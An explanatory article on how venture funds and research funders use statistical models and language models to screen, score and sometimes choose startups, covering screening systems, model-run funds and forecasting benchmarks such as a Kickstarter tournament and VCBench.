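# Algorithmic capital allocation and who steers the direction of technology

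## How does money steer technology, and who holds the wheel today?

Capital allocation means deciding which companies, projects and research fields receive money. For new technology, these decisions are made mainly by company managers with research budgets, officials who fund science, and investors who buy shares in young firms. Many of them now use statistical models, and more recently large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text), to find candidates, score them and sometimes choose among them, a practice called algorithmic capital allocation. It has drawn attention partly because funding strongly influences which technologies exist, and partly because of the argument, known as gradual disempowerment, that people could lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces their participation.

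### Rate and direction

Innovation has a rate (how fast technology as a whole advances) and a direction (which technologies advance). Economists have mostly worried about the rate. Firms invest too little in research because much of the benefit goes to others, so governments add funding through grants and tax credits. A common view is that the choice of which technologies to pursue is then better left to markets than to officials.

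The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu disputes that last step in *Distorted Innovation* (2023). He notes that the chemistry of Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch led both to synthetic fertiliser and to the mass production of stronger explosives. Few people would put the same social value on the two. In a milder case, Americans in the 2010s spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and more than $30 billion on dietary supplements, which lack good evidence of any benefit.

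Acemoglu gives five reasons why the pursuit of profit may steer research toward the wrong technologies. Some technologies, such as fossil fuels, do damage that isn't included in their price. Some have a higher markup, the seller's margin over production cost, and so attract research that would do more good elsewhere. Researchers follow fashions. Technologies also create winners and losers, which profits don't reflect, and firms may all pursue one technology because nobody coordinates a move to a better one. He tries to measure only the damage and the markups, because officials could in principle calculate those without guessing which technology will succeed.

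His model has two competing technologies and scientists who go where the profits are. He compares the mix that results with the mix that would do most for welfare:

- **Automation against tools that make workers more productive.** The best ratio of automation to the alternative is about 18% below the market's. Firms automate too much, in this account, because the wage they save is larger than the true cost to society of the worker's time.
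- **Curative against preventive medicine.** Acemoglu estimates markups of 170% for cures and 46% for prevention. The best ratio of cures to prevention is then less than half of the actual one.
- **Dirty against clean car technology.** The best ratio of dirty to clean is roughly half the market's if one counts only climate damage to the United States. With worldwide damage included, almost no fossil-fuel innovation would be worth having.

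The inputs are rough, and Acemoglu calls the results suggestive. The markups come from company accounts, and for medicine he took parameters from data on research by disease, because no detailed data separate cures from prevention. The model also includes path dependence, meaning that past advances in a field make the next ones easier. On a scale from zero (none) to one (the upper limit), he estimates it at 0.23 for automation and at 0.07 or zero for medicine. Early funding decisions can therefore have lasting effects, though more in some fields than in others. He concedes that governments might choose worse than markets do, and that interest groups would try to capture any policy to redirect technology.

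A market can also work perfectly and still take a direction that society would not choose. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, contrast navigation systems, which let people who do not know a city work as drivers, with self-driving cars, which may remove the job. Competitive firms in their model adopt whatever technology A yields the most output F, so they stop where ∂F/∂A = 0. A planner who could move money freely between people would do the same and then share out the proceeds. Without such transfers the planner's condition becomes

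Σᵢ θᵢ uᵢ′(cᵢ) ∂eᵢ/∂A = 0,

where eᵢ is the earnings of person i, uᵢ′(cᵢ) is the value to that person of a little more consumption, and θᵢ is the weight that society gives them. Put in invented numbers: one design yields output of 100, of which workers get 50, and a rival design yields 98, of which workers get 60. Firms build the design that yields 100. A society that cares a good deal about workers, and has no reliable way to compensate them, would rather have the one that yields 98.

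This argument has limits. In a revised version of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that steering is worth more where safety nets work badly. As technology devalues labour, the benefit of steering rises at first, but past a threshold it falls and redistribution becomes the better tool.

In both models, resources move towards the more profitable technology more or less by themselves. In practice, investors, research directors and grant panels have to guess what will pay off, often years ahead.

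### The four powers of steering

Steering technology through money involves four separate powers, and different people can hold each of them.

| Power | What it consists of | In a venture fund | In a public grant programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Deciding what could receive money at all | Founders pitch; investors also go looking for companies that never pitched | Officials write the call; scientists apply |
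| Filtering | Cutting a large pool to the few that get a close look | Junior staff, or a model, discard most companies | Staff and reviewers reject weak applications |
| Choosing | Committing the money | Partners approve a deal | A panel ranks the finalists and an official signs the award |
| Reversing | Withdrawing or redirecting money later | Investors stay out of the next round or replace the management | The agency ends the grant or declines to renew it |

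The division matters because the final vote can look more powerful than it is. A partner cannot choose a company that an associate rejected in the first week, so whoever filters has a kind of veto, usually unrecorded, over whoever chooses. Reversing a decision is difficult because it takes information about mistakes, and a fund gets very little of that from the companies it turned away. It may learn years later that one of them did well with another investor's money, but it will not learn what would have become of the ones that nobody backed.

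### Inside a venture fund

Venture capital is money that professional funds invest in young companies in exchange for shares. A fund is a limited partnership with a fixed life, typically ten years with optional extensions of one or two years, according to the yearbook of the American venture firms' trade association (NVCA, 2026). The general partner is the venture firm, which chooses and manages the investments. The limited partners, which include pension funds and university endowments, supply most of the money but have no role in day-to-day decisions. A teacher whose pension fund is a limited partner helps to pay for new technology without holding any of the four powers over it. The pension fund's managers can influence the venture firm only crudely, by staying out of its next fund.

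General partners typically charge 2% of committed capital a year and keep 20% of the profits above an agreed minimum. A $1 billion fund therefore pays $20 million a year in fees however it performs, which gives a firm a reason to raise large funds whatever it plans to invest in.

Venture investors work in stages. Sourcing is finding companies, and screening narrows them to the few that people examine closely. In due diligence, investors check the founders, product, market and accounts, and then they negotiate price and terms. They spend years advising the company, often from a board seat, and decide at each new round whether to invest more. At the exit, the fund sells its shares through a stock market listing or the sale of the whole company. Among venture-backed companies that listed in 2025, the median time since the first venture round was 7.85 years, a record, and NVCA cites a limited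 partner with funds that still hold companies after 15 to 20 years. Investors, and anyone who wants to train a model on final outcomes, can therefore wait most of a decade to find out whether a choice was right.

Most of the profit comes from a handful of companies, because an investor can lose no more than the stake while the possible gain is unlimited. In 1957 the American Research and Development Corporation put $70,000 into Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, and got back about $355 million over fourteen years. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies. Twelve fail completely, seven return the stake and one returns fifty times the stake. The fund has turned $100 million into $285 million. Without that one company, it would have turned $95 million into $35 million.

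Real portfolios look much like this. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) cites earlier research on one fund that made about 55% of its gross returns from about 8% of its investments. In the paper's own data, only 15% to 24% of companies earned their investors a net profit, depending on what the money could have earned elsewhere. Rejecting a company that later becomes hugely successful costs a fund far more than backing one that fails, so a screening method that is right more often will not necessarily make more money.

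### How a model scores a candidate

A predictive model is trained on a table of past startups, with one row per company. The columns hold facts an investor could have known at the time, such as industry, location, money raised and the founders' earlier jobs. A last column records a later outcome, such as whether the company raised another round. Training adjusts the model's internal weights until its predictions fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. The analyst then enters a new company and gets an estimate, such as a 12% chance of success, to rank it against others. Mazet Sonilhac, in *Looking at venture capitalists in the rearview mirror*, calls such algorithms backward-looking in essence, since they extrapolate from past data. People still decide what counts as success, because they choose which outcome the model predicts.

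A large language model does not need such a table. It is trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then to follow instructions, so an investor can give it a pitch document and ask in ordinary English for a summary, score or ranking. The answer depends on the wording of the request and on associations in the training text. Some of the work is clerical. Jackson and Strebulaev used a language model to extract the biography of each person listed on venture firms' archived websites, while assistants collected the same details by hand as a check. The two methods gave similar coverage. The biographies could be checked right away, but it may be years before anyone can check a new startup's score.

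### Who steered before the algorithms

Jackson and Strebulaev used the same archived websites, together with commercial databases, to compile a record of just over 103,000 people affiliated with US venture firms between 1996 and 2025. Only 37,290 of them were investment professionals, and 16,425 were linked to at least one specific investment. Of those, 38% were credited with at least one success, which they define as a stock market listing, a valuation of at least $1 billion, or a sale for at least five times the capital raised.

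Profits were even more concentrated. The data allowed a profit estimate for 12,151 investors, whose investments made about $1.2 trillion in net profits, in 2024 dollars. The top 1%, about 120 people, accounted for about 57% of that total, and the top 5%, about 600 people, for about 90%.

These shares somewhat exaggerate how few people mattered. At most 40% of the investors made a profit over their careers, and the others' losses reduce the total, so the winners' share of net profit is larger than their share of all the gains. Ranking investors by profit also relies on hindsight, and it leaves out those who lost a fortune on a bad idea but still steered technology for a while.

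Control over the money is a better measure, and it is also concentrated. The United States had 2,984 venture firms in 2025, but ten funds raised 32.9% of that year's new capital. In the first quarter of 2026, five firms raised 73.1% of that quarter's new capital, according to the data company PitchBook (2026). In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, Lerner and Nanda (2020) had already raised the concern that a relatively small number of investors shape where much of the capital behind radical technological change goes, and that only a narrow band of technologies suits their way of investing.

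Skill explains part of the concentration. An investor with five earlier successes is more likely to succeed on the next deal, by a margin equal to 47% of the average success rate. But a reputation for success also helps produce more of it. Jackson and Strebulaev show this using the Midas List, *Forbes* magazine's yearly ranking of 100 top venture investors. They rebuilt the ranking from deal records, then compared investors who made the list unexpectedly with those who should have made it but did not. Over the next few years, the unexpected entrants were about 5.5 percentage points more likely, in a given year, to make an investment that later succeeded, roughly a tenth more than the average. Companies they already held did no better, which suggests that the publicity gave them access to better startups.

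The evidence has weaknesses. The rebuilt list included only about 60% of the American venture investors whom *Forbes* named. In a narrower comparison of people just above and just below the cut-off, the effect on overall success was not statistically significant, although the listed investors did back more companies that later reached a $5 billion valuation. Still, a published ranking seems to have changed which investors got to fund which companies, without any machine learning.

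The most successful investors also resemble one another. Among those with six or more successes, 5.4% were women, and nearly a quarter had an MBA from Harvard or Stanford. A model that takes over the filtering at a venture firm replaces a small and rather uniform group of people, so it is fair to compare the model with that group.

### Venture capital beside other research money

Companies that once had venture backing account for 41% of the value of the US stock market and 62% of public companies' research and development (R&D) spending, according to 2021 estimates that Jackson and Strebulaev cite. These shares reflect the lasting influence of past venture investment more than investors' present control. For example, Google's research budget is now set by its managers, not by the investors who backed it in the 1990s.

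U.S. R&D spending reached an estimated $993 billion in 2024, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the federal agency that produces the official count. Business funded 75% of the 2024 total, while the federal government remained the largest funder of basic research, with 40.6%, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biology societies. A newer survey figure in SSTI's *Useful Stats* puts R&D by businesses at $765 billion in 2024, up 6.9% from the year before.

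Federal money can change direction abruptly. Federal R&D funding was $199.3 billion in fiscal 2024 and a preliminary $188.6 billion in 2025, with $153.7 billion proposed for 2026, according to NCSES budget tables. The proposal would cut defence research by 3.4% and energy research by 67.3%, a far larger shift than most venture firms could make.

Venture investment rose 51% to $320 billion in 2025. That implies about $212 billion in 2024, or roughly a fifth of that year's R&D. The comparison is loose, because startups also spend venture money on sales staff and rent, and because their research is already included in the business R&D total. In the first nine months of 2026, venture investment reached $515.8 billion, already about 44% above the previous full-year record, according to NVCA's quarterly Venture Monitor (2026).

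Venture firms don't supply all of this money. Hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds, corporations and other outside investors took part in deals worth 83% of the 2025 total, and NVCA estimates that they contributed at least $80 billion themselves. A few huge deals account for much of the money. In the first quarter of 2026, five companies received $195.6 billion. Investors don't need a scoring model to notice companies of that size. Excluding deals of $100 million or more, investors put about $105 billion into nearly 15,000 deals in 2025, an average of $7.1 million each. Filtering has the most influence on who gets money among these smaller deals, because there are far more candidates than anyone can read about.

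## How much of a venture investor's work do algorithms already do?

Venture firms have automated filtering first. At the firms that rely most on AI, software now does much of the searching for startups and makes most of the rejections, but people still choose almost all of the investments.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. The four University of Oxford researchers held 30 interviews between May and December 2025 with people at venture firms, from partners to machine-learning engineers, mostly in Europe and North America. They used industry lists, direct approaches and referrals to find firms that make substantial use of AI, so the interviews describe leading adopters and can't show how common any practice is. The evidence also relies on what people said about their own systems.

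### How a screening system works

A screening system begins by collecting data on companies, including many that have never approached the venture firm. Firms buy databases from providers such as Crunchbase and Dealroom, add official company registers, and use programs to copy information from websites. They look for early signs of growth. Registers show new companies and changes of shareholders, and job adverts show hiring. Web traffic may reflect customer interest, and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, may mean that a product is progressing. Some firms also look for projects that are not yet companies in scientific publications and at university technology-transfer offices.

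Some firms build all this themselves. Many smaller ones rent a vendor's platform and set filters for region, sector and stage. Others hire a specialist studio to run the system for them.

The next job is to make the data comparable. One startup may report monthly revenue and another annual revenue, and a founder's career may appear as a CV in one file and a paragraph in another. Software, often a large language model, converts this material into the same fields for every company and stores the results in the firm's contact database.

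A model then gives each company a numerical score. Some firms base the score mainly on the business, some on its traction (signs that customers want the product), and some on the founders. A founder may earn points for seniority, for an earlier company that was sold or went public, or for backing from well-regarded investors. Several firms now give less weight to university degrees and more to work experience. Two firms can therefore rate the same founder quite differently before anyone has met her.

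Finally, the firm sets a threshold. Companies above it enter a ranked queue for people to review, and most of the others get no further attention. At one small European fund, the system takes in about 1,000 leads a week and forwards a few dozen. Other firms cut tens of thousands of companies to a few hundred. A partner at a small North American fund estimated that only the top 5% to 7% of teams get a partner's direct attention.

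These percentages are less dramatic than they look, because partners never saw most startups before either, and a firm that scans ten times as many companies can reject a larger share and still meet as many founders. A press release on the research from Saïd Business School says that fewer startups now receive direct partner attention, but the interviews provide no earlier count for comparison. They do support the narrower claim that, at these firms, a rule someone wrote in advance now rejects many of the startups that a junior employee used to reject one at a time.

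A higher threshold leaves investors fewer weak companies to review but screens out more good ones. Some firms keep their filters loose to avoid missing unusual founders. That makes sense because missing a success is expensive, but reviewing the extra companies uses up some of the time the software saved. Investors in older companies have more revenue data and can rely on it more heavily.

### Inside DealsFlow

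Tang and Carson (2026), in *DealsFlow*, describe a system in daily use at Sapphire Capital Partners, a British manager of early-stage funds. It handles applications that founders send in. A language model rates each application, and ordinary program code combines the ratings and can only lower them. The steps are as follows:

1. An analyst uploads the pitch decks, the slides in which founders present their companies. The language model extracts a profile that includes the sector, stage, revenue, founders and amount sought.
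2. The software fetches the company's entry in the official register and runs up to ten web searches on its founders, competitors, customers and market. Each page it retrieves gets a number, so that the model can cite it.
3. The model gives a score from 0 to 100 in six categories and labels the evidence behind each score. The evidence may come from the web, from the register or only from the founders' own deck.
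4. Code applies a ceiling to market, financials, traction and differentiation (what sets the company apart from rivals). If only the deck supports one of these scores, it can't exceed 78 for an early-stage company, 70 if the stage is unknown and 60 for a more mature one.
5. A second call to the same model, the "sceptic", looks for contradictions and implausible claims. It can take up to 20 points off a category but can't add any.
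6. Companies that pass go on to a longer evaluation and eventually to people.

The overall score S is a weighted average:

S = (1.0 × vision + 1.5 × market + 1.5 × financials + 2.0 × founders + 1.5 × traction + 1.5 × differentiation) / 9

Suppose an early-stage startup receives invented scores of 80 for vision, 85 for market, 70 for financials, 80 for founders, 90 for traction and 75 for differentiation. Its average is 80. The searches find no support for the market and traction claims, so the ceiling reduces both scores to 78 and the average falls to 76.8. The sceptic then finds a contradiction in a founder's career history and lowers the founders score to 65. The average drops to 74.3, and the company fails because the pass mark is 75.

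Tang and Carson agreed on the weights with the fund's investment committee rather than deriving them from past data. They gave founders the most weight, in line with surveys of how venture capitalists decide. The ceiling also has a large effect on older companies with little public information. A growth-stage company with no outside evidence can't score above 73.3, even with perfect marks in every category.

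A fund can set DealsFlow to automatically reject applications below a threshold, but the software can't approve an investment. Of the four powers of steering, it can therefore exercise filtering but not choosing. Anyone who overrides its recommendation has to give a reason, which the system stores.

Tang and Carson tested how much work DealsFlow saves on 20 new applications. For each application, one analyst did the usual review by hand and another used DealsFlow. The average analyst time fell from 44.7 minutes by hand to 18.9 with DealsFlow, half of which was spent checking sources and correcting errors. Reviewers found that the cited source fully supported 84% of 240 claims, but 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. Both analysts work with the fund manager, and nobody compared their conclusions.

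The corrections matter most for automatic rejections, because analysts can only correct reports they open. Reviewers found outside evidence in seven of the 32 categories that the system had marked as lacking it. A ceiling could therefore hold down a score without good reason, and an automatic rejection would leave the mistake uncorrected. Tang and Carson recommend that firms regularly review a sample of automatic rejections.

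Bae, Malberg and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked at venture firms, take another approach in *DIALECTIC*. Their system imitates a debate between investors. It starts with four broad questions about the company, its team, its product and its market. A language model breaks these into a tree of narrower questions specific to the company's industry, then answers them from the available data and web searches. It then writes five arguments for investing and five against. In separate calls, the model criticises each argument, grades it on 14 criteria and rewrites it. In the best-performing version, four arguments remain on each side after two rounds of this.

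The decision score is the total grade of the arguments in favour, minus the total for those against, plus an adjustment for how cautious the investor wants to be. A startup ranks high when the model grades the case for it as more convincing than the case against. The score isn't itself a forecast, but Bae and colleagues also test how well it predicts success. The investor can review every company above a cut-off or only the top N. With the second method, a company's chances of being reviewed depend partly on who else applied that month.

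Bae and colleagues tested the system on 259 startups from the watchlists of five funds. The funds had invested in six of them, so nearly all the decisions were rejections, even among companies that investors were already watching.

### What happens to the shortlist

Software does less as a deal gets closer to being funded. The table shows how the firms that Hellmann and colleagues studied typically divide the work.

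| Stage | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Collects signs of growth and sends alerts | Build relationships with founders, sometimes before a company shows up in the data |
| Screening | Scores, ranks and discards | Set the thresholds and review the top of the queue |
| Due diligence | Transcribes calls, analyses sales records, sorts contract clauses by risk, drafts memos | Meet the founders, interpret the findings, take responsibility for the memo |
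| Committee | Looks for weak arguments, compares the deal with past decisions | Vote |
| Terms | Finds comparable past deals, flags missing clauses | Negotiate, set the price and sign |
| After investing | Tracks company figures, suggests job candidates and customers | Advise founders and make introductions |
| Exit | Lists possible buyers, at a few firms | Decide when and how to sell |

Investors insisted that they still need to meet founders during due diligence, especially when a company is little more than a team with an idea. Some firms use software to look for traits such as persistence in meeting transcripts and emails. Others tried personality tests, including Myers–Briggs, and dropped them because the results were too noisy. Several refuse to use tools that claim to read character from a face or voice, partly because these may penalise people who are less expressive.

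The software's work overlaps most with that of junior analysts, who traditionally prepare data and do the first round of screening. Many firms are cutting these jobs or leaving them empty, according to Hellmann and colleagues. These jobs are also the usual way into the profession, so a firm that stops hiring analysts may later have fewer partners who learned to judge a startup without a ranking. For this reason, some firms still have junior staff write investment memos, using the AI draft only as a starting point.

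Several firms feed performance data from their investments back into the models that score new candidates, so the software also affects the next round of screening.

### Why committees remain human

At almost all of the firms, only people vote on investments. Interviewees said that limited partners back general partners, not models, and expect traceable reasoning and people who are accountable for the result. They also said that some regulated settings require a recorded human sign-off on each investment. Several firms looked into giving AI an advisory vote, but they found its answers hard to interpret and the systems too agreeable or too fragile to offer an independent opinion.

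Some of these obstacles may last longer than others. Better models could solve the problem of agreeableness, and a person can satisfy a sign-off rule without thinking hard about the deal. The demand for accountability looks more durable, but it depends on what limited partners will accept, and some have already invested in funds that let a model choose the investments.

Hellmann and colleagues add their own argument that investing in an unusual company takes conviction, which current AI can't have. They define conviction as a strong belief in the absence of good data and a willingness to bear the consequences. They also say that AI has no gut feelings because it isn't sentient. This explains why investors value human judgement, but it doesn't settle whether they need it, since a model wouldn't have to feel anything to pick good companies.

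Limited partners are also pushing firms to use more AI. Alternative Credit Investor's *LPs unanimous on importance of GPs demonstrating AI capabilities* (2026) reports on a survey of limited partners by Edelman Smithfield, a financial communications firm. All respondents said it was important for fund managers to show that they can use AI in areas such as sourcing and due diligence. They also wanted concrete evidence and did not want managers to exaggerate AI's role in decisions. A fund manager can meet both demands by automating all the work that comes before the investment vote.

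Some committees have begun to use AI in their meetings. In the business school's press release, Hellmann says that investors may now question an AI agent, ask it to play devil's advocate or ask for a consultative vote, but that it can't formally vote.

Two of the firms interviewed went further. Both are small by the study's measure, with less than $500 million under management, and invest in more mature startups. The European firm's committee consists of two general partners and a model, and it considers a deal only if the model has given a positive signal.

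The North American firm has no conventional committee. It invests when several of its models agree, always on predefined terms and never as the lead investor, who negotiates the price and conditions of a funding round. It does not measure the founders' quality directly, because it considers this too noisy, and looks instead at the record of the company's earlier investors. Its models therefore rely on the choices of other investors, most of them presumably human. If every fund worked this way, none would lead rounds or make the earlier judgements that the models measure.

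### How common is any of this?

No survey gives a reliable figure for the whole industry, because the answers depend heavily on who replied and what the question counted as using AI.

The highest figure, 71%, comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Venture Capital operations* (Ronco and Barontini, 2024). Ronco and Barontini sent a questionnaire to 458 European venture capitalists, and 22 of the 31 who replied said they used AI. Nineteen of the 22 used it for screening, about three quarters for due diligence and none for structuring deals. All but one had started in 2022 or later. Investors interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, as Ronco and Barontini acknowledge, and 23 of the 31 placed at least half of their investments in Italy. The survey also counted general tools such as ChatGPT, so the 71% includes investors who use AI for much less than rejecting companies.

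The replies also show why investors' impressions need checking. About three quarters of those using AI said it shortened due diligence, but Ronco and Barontini found no statistically significant difference in the reported length of due diligence between firms with and without AI. The sample of 31 is too small to rule out a difference.

A broader survey shows much less use. In February 2026, S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026), which sells data to investors, surveyed limited partners and people in private equity and venture capital. Private equity funds buy stakes in unlisted companies, often mature ones. Only 31% of respondents had somewhat or fully integrated AI into due diligence, the area with the highest adoption, and 64% rated AI ineffective for finding deals. The most common obstacle, named by 49%, was a lack of expertise. PostTrade 360, which covered the same research, reported that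 the due diligence figure was just under one in four among general partners. The gap may come from the choice of respondents.

S&P's results are consistent with the Oxford interviews. Only 26% of the general partners in the survey named venture capital as a strategy, against 45% for traditional buyouts, the purchase of whole companies or controlling stakes. A buyout firm has fewer candidates to sort through, so it has less use for a model that rejects 96% of them. The news site Sifted reported in 2025 that around a third of venture investors found at least half of their deals through AI tools. That figure measures sourcing and doesn't show how many companies a model had rejected.

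Employees also don't always use the tools their firms own. PE Insights' *Private equity’s AI reckoning has nothing to do with technology* describes internal systems at private equity firms whose suggestions were relevant about 30% of the time, a high rate for the industry, but many employees ignored them. Hellmann and colleagues similarly heard that where senior partners are sceptical, data teams produce dashboards that rarely enter the firm's main debates. Firms that know their limited partners want to see AI also have a reason to overstate how much they use it. Adoption figures are self-reported and can't distinguish a model that shapes every shortlist from one that appears mainly in presentations to investors.

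### Funds that let a model choose

A few funds advertise that a model picks their investments. The largest in the recent coverage is QuantumLight, which Nik Storonsky, the head of the financial app Revolut, founded with Ilya Kondrashov in 2022. It raised $250 million for its first fund, and Axios (2025) reported that an AI would make all the decisions. Storonsky had put in about $60 million himself, according to Fortune (2024). QuantumLight closed a second fund of $500 million in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Revolut’s Nik Storonsky closes a $500m fund for his algorithm-run venture firm* (2026).

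Kondrashov, quoted in Finextra, argues for the method by saying that machines have perfect memories and aren't swayed by emotions. By May 2025 the firm had made 17 investments, all recommended by its model. This shows that the firm funds nothing without the model's recommendation, but people may still decide which recommendations to fund. To judge how much say they have, one would need to know how many recommendations the firm turned down, and why.

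QuantumLight's results are also hard to judge from outside. Raison (2026), an investment company with an interest in selling its clients access to the fund, says that the first fund consistently ranks among the top 10% of venture funds worldwide, but gives no returns to support the claim. Holdings such as Lovable, an AI coding company, have grown quickly, but the fund began investing in 2022 and has had little time to sell its shares. Any ranking therefore depends largely on what other investors have recently been willing to pay for such shares.

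The other examples are smaller or less automated. Crowdfund Insider's *D3VC Fund I Update* covers a fund with 19 early-stage companies that AI selected. The fund's managers say that the data so far "proves the model works". One of the gains they report is a stake now worth 1.24 times what they paid, a gain too small to distinguish skill from luck. One of the 19 is an investment in another fund, which gives it access to startups like those selected by Y Combinator, a well-known startup programme. This portfolio therefore also relies partly on other people's screening.

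DVC, another venture firm, has a $75 million fund. According to *DVC replaces analysts with AI and LPs, launches $75M Series A/B fund*, it dismissed its analysts and gave AI tools to its limited partners, several of them technology founders, who now help run the investment process.

All of this is small compared with the venture industry. QuantumLight's two funds together have $750 million to invest over several years, less than 0.2% of what American venture deals took in during the first nine months of 2026. Axios also notes that the last venture firm to let algorithms dictate its investments eventually abandoned the algorithms.

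## Can models pick successful ventures better than people can?

Funds that let a model choose investments are too few and too young for their returns to show whether models choose well. Researchers have tested forecasts instead, and in the most careful of these tests, the best language models ranked crowdfunding campaigns more accurately than people did. There is weaker evidence that models can find the rare companies whose returns pay back a whole venture fund.

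### A forecasting tournament

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used 30 technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds products that are not yet on the market. All the projects were American, sought at least $10,000 and had launched after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 turned each campaign page into an anonymous summary of about 500 words, leaving out the product's name, the website and the money raised so far.

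Each of 19 language models then compared the projects in pairs, wrote a short analysis and predicted which of the two would raise more. Thirty projects make 435 pairs, and each model compared every pair in both orders because the order can affect the answer, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by number of wins. Csaszar and colleagues collected all the forecasts over three days in the autumn of 2025 and filed them in a public archive before they knew the results.

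People worked from the same summaries. A group of 346 managers, recruited online, judged three pairs each, and their answers were combined into one ranking. Three other people, whom the paper calls "investors", ranked all 30 projects on paper while being filmed, without using any technology. They had worked in fields such as investment banking and venture capital, but all were MBA students or recent graduates, so the test did not include anyone with a long record of picking startups.

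The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which shows how closely a predicted order matches the real one:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of projects and dᵢ is the gap between project i's predicted and actual place. A perfect ranking scores 1, a fully reversed one scores −1, and random guessing averages 0. Because the gaps are squared, large errors lower ρ far more than small ones. With five projects, a forecaster who swaps first with second and fourth with fifth has four gaps of one place, so the squares add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. A forecaster who only swaps first with last has two gaps of four places, so the squares add up to 32 and ρ is −0.6.

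| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | 50% or less |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The last column takes the money raised by a forecaster's five favourites and divides it by the money raised by the actual top five.

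Gemini's lead over the pooled managers is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063, just short of the usual threshold for significance) because 30 projects is a small sample. The average model scored 0.51, also above the best investor. But scores varied widely between models, and not always as expected. Anthropic's Claude models ranked near the bottom of the models tested despite doing well on most standard tests, and a small version of Google's Gemma beat a much larger one. An investor who had to choose a model beforehand could easily have chosen a mediocre one.

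Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects, this time with only models. Scores were slightly lower, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and most of the GPT-5 family again did well. Of the three standard benchmarks they checked, only scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, were significantly related to how well the models forecast. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the tournament, and they probably forecast better if that relationship holds.

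Averaging the scores of Gemini, the best model, with those of the best investor made the forecasts worse, lowering the correlation to 0.67. Averaging helps most when forecasters are about equally good and make different mistakes, but Gemini was clearly better here. The study combined only finished rankings, so people could not read the model's analysis and dispute it. Still, the researchers warn that a human check on a stronger forecaster can reduce accuracy, so using one to keep people in control may make forecasts worse.

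The managers ranked the projects in a nearly random order, yet their five favourites captured 85% of the money raised by the actual top five. This happened because two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised $911,000 between them, or 78% of the top five's total. Anyone who put both among their five favourites did very well on this measure, however they ranked the other 28. The measure therefore can't show much about skill. But a venture fund's results also depend on a few companies, so its partners might reasonably prefer the pooled managers to the best investor.

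Some of the models' advantage may come from knowing what crowdfunders like to buy. Thirteen of the projects were physical products and 17 were apps, websites or other software, and the eight that raised the most were all physical products. A forecaster who ranked every physical product above every piece of software, and guessed the order within each group, would on average have got 69% of the pairs right, with a rank correlation of about 0.54. That is better than the best investor and about as good as the average model. However, such a rule is much easier to notice afterwards, and the best models did considerably better than it. Knowing what crowdfunders like to buy would help less with a venture fund's choice between 20 software companies.

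### When the model has already read the ending

If a language model is asked whether a website for renting out spare rooms, founded in 2008, will succeed, it may draw on training data about Airbnb's later success instead of making a forecast. This is look-ahead bias, the use of information that nobody had at the time of the decision. It can make a model that can't forecast do well in tests on past companies, and the investor only finds out when the model has to judge companies whose outcomes aren't in its training data.

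Csaszar and colleagues avoided the problem by asking about results that did not exist yet. This method requires waiting for them. A Kickstarter campaign ends within weeks, but a venture investment may take most of a decade to pay off, and by then the model that made the forecast will be long out of date. Most researchers who test venture forecasting therefore use old companies and try to hide which ones they are.

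*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 9,000 founders, mostly of American companies that started between 2010 and 2018. The model sees a founder's education, earlier jobs and industry, and must predict whether the company became a great success. The researchers removed names, places and dates, and replaced each university with its position in a world ranking and each job's dates with a rough length of time.

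They then asked other models to identify 300 of the successful founders, chosen because famous people are the hardest to hide. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 77% of them before the anonymisation and 15% afterwards. Without web search, DeepSeek-R1 identified 17% before and 1.3% afterwards. There was no reason to ask the models in the main test to identify anyone, so they probably recognised few of the founders.

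When GPT-4o saw profiles that hid only the founder's name, 45.8% of its picks were successes, against 29.1% when the profiles were fully anonymised. Some of the drop may come from useful details lost in anonymisation, but Chen and colleagues suspect that recognition explains more of it. Investors should therefore be suspicious of any impressive backtest (a trial of a method on past data) in which a language model could see company names.

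Even when founders' profiles are anonymous, a model trained in the 2020s can draw on training data about which industries did well in the 2010s, whereas an investor in 2012 had to guess which ones would.

### Eleven successes in a hundred, or twenty-two?

VCBench reports precision, the share of a forecaster's picks that succeed. A company counts as a success if it was acquired or went public at a valuation above $500 million, or if it raised more than $500 million. Picking American startups at random gives a precision of 1.9%, compared with 3.2% for Y Combinator and 5.6% for leading venture firms.

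DeepSeek-V3 had the highest precision of the nine language models, at more than six times the random rate. Successes make up 9% of the VCBench profiles, nearly five times their 1.9% share in the market, because Chen and colleagues included extra successes to make the results more stable. They warn that precision doesn't shrink in proportion when successes become rarer, so we can't multiply 1.9% by six and conclude that about 11% of the model's picks would succeed in the market.

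A better estimate calculates the model's pick rate separately for founders who succeed and founders who fail. If 9% of 100,000 founders succeed, there are 9,000 successes and 91,000 failures. DeepSeek-V3 picked 3% of the successes, which would be 270 founders. Its precision, the share of its picks that succeeded, was 59.1%, so it would also pick about 187 of the failures, or 0.205%. If only 1.9% of founders succeeded and both pick rates stayed the same, the model would pick 57 of the 1,900 successes and about 201 of the 98,100 failures. Its precision would then be about 22%.

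Precision depends strongly on the base rate, the share of successes among all candidates. The model in the example separates successes from failures equally well in both cases, but its precision falls from 59% to 22% because there are many more failures for it to pick by mistake.

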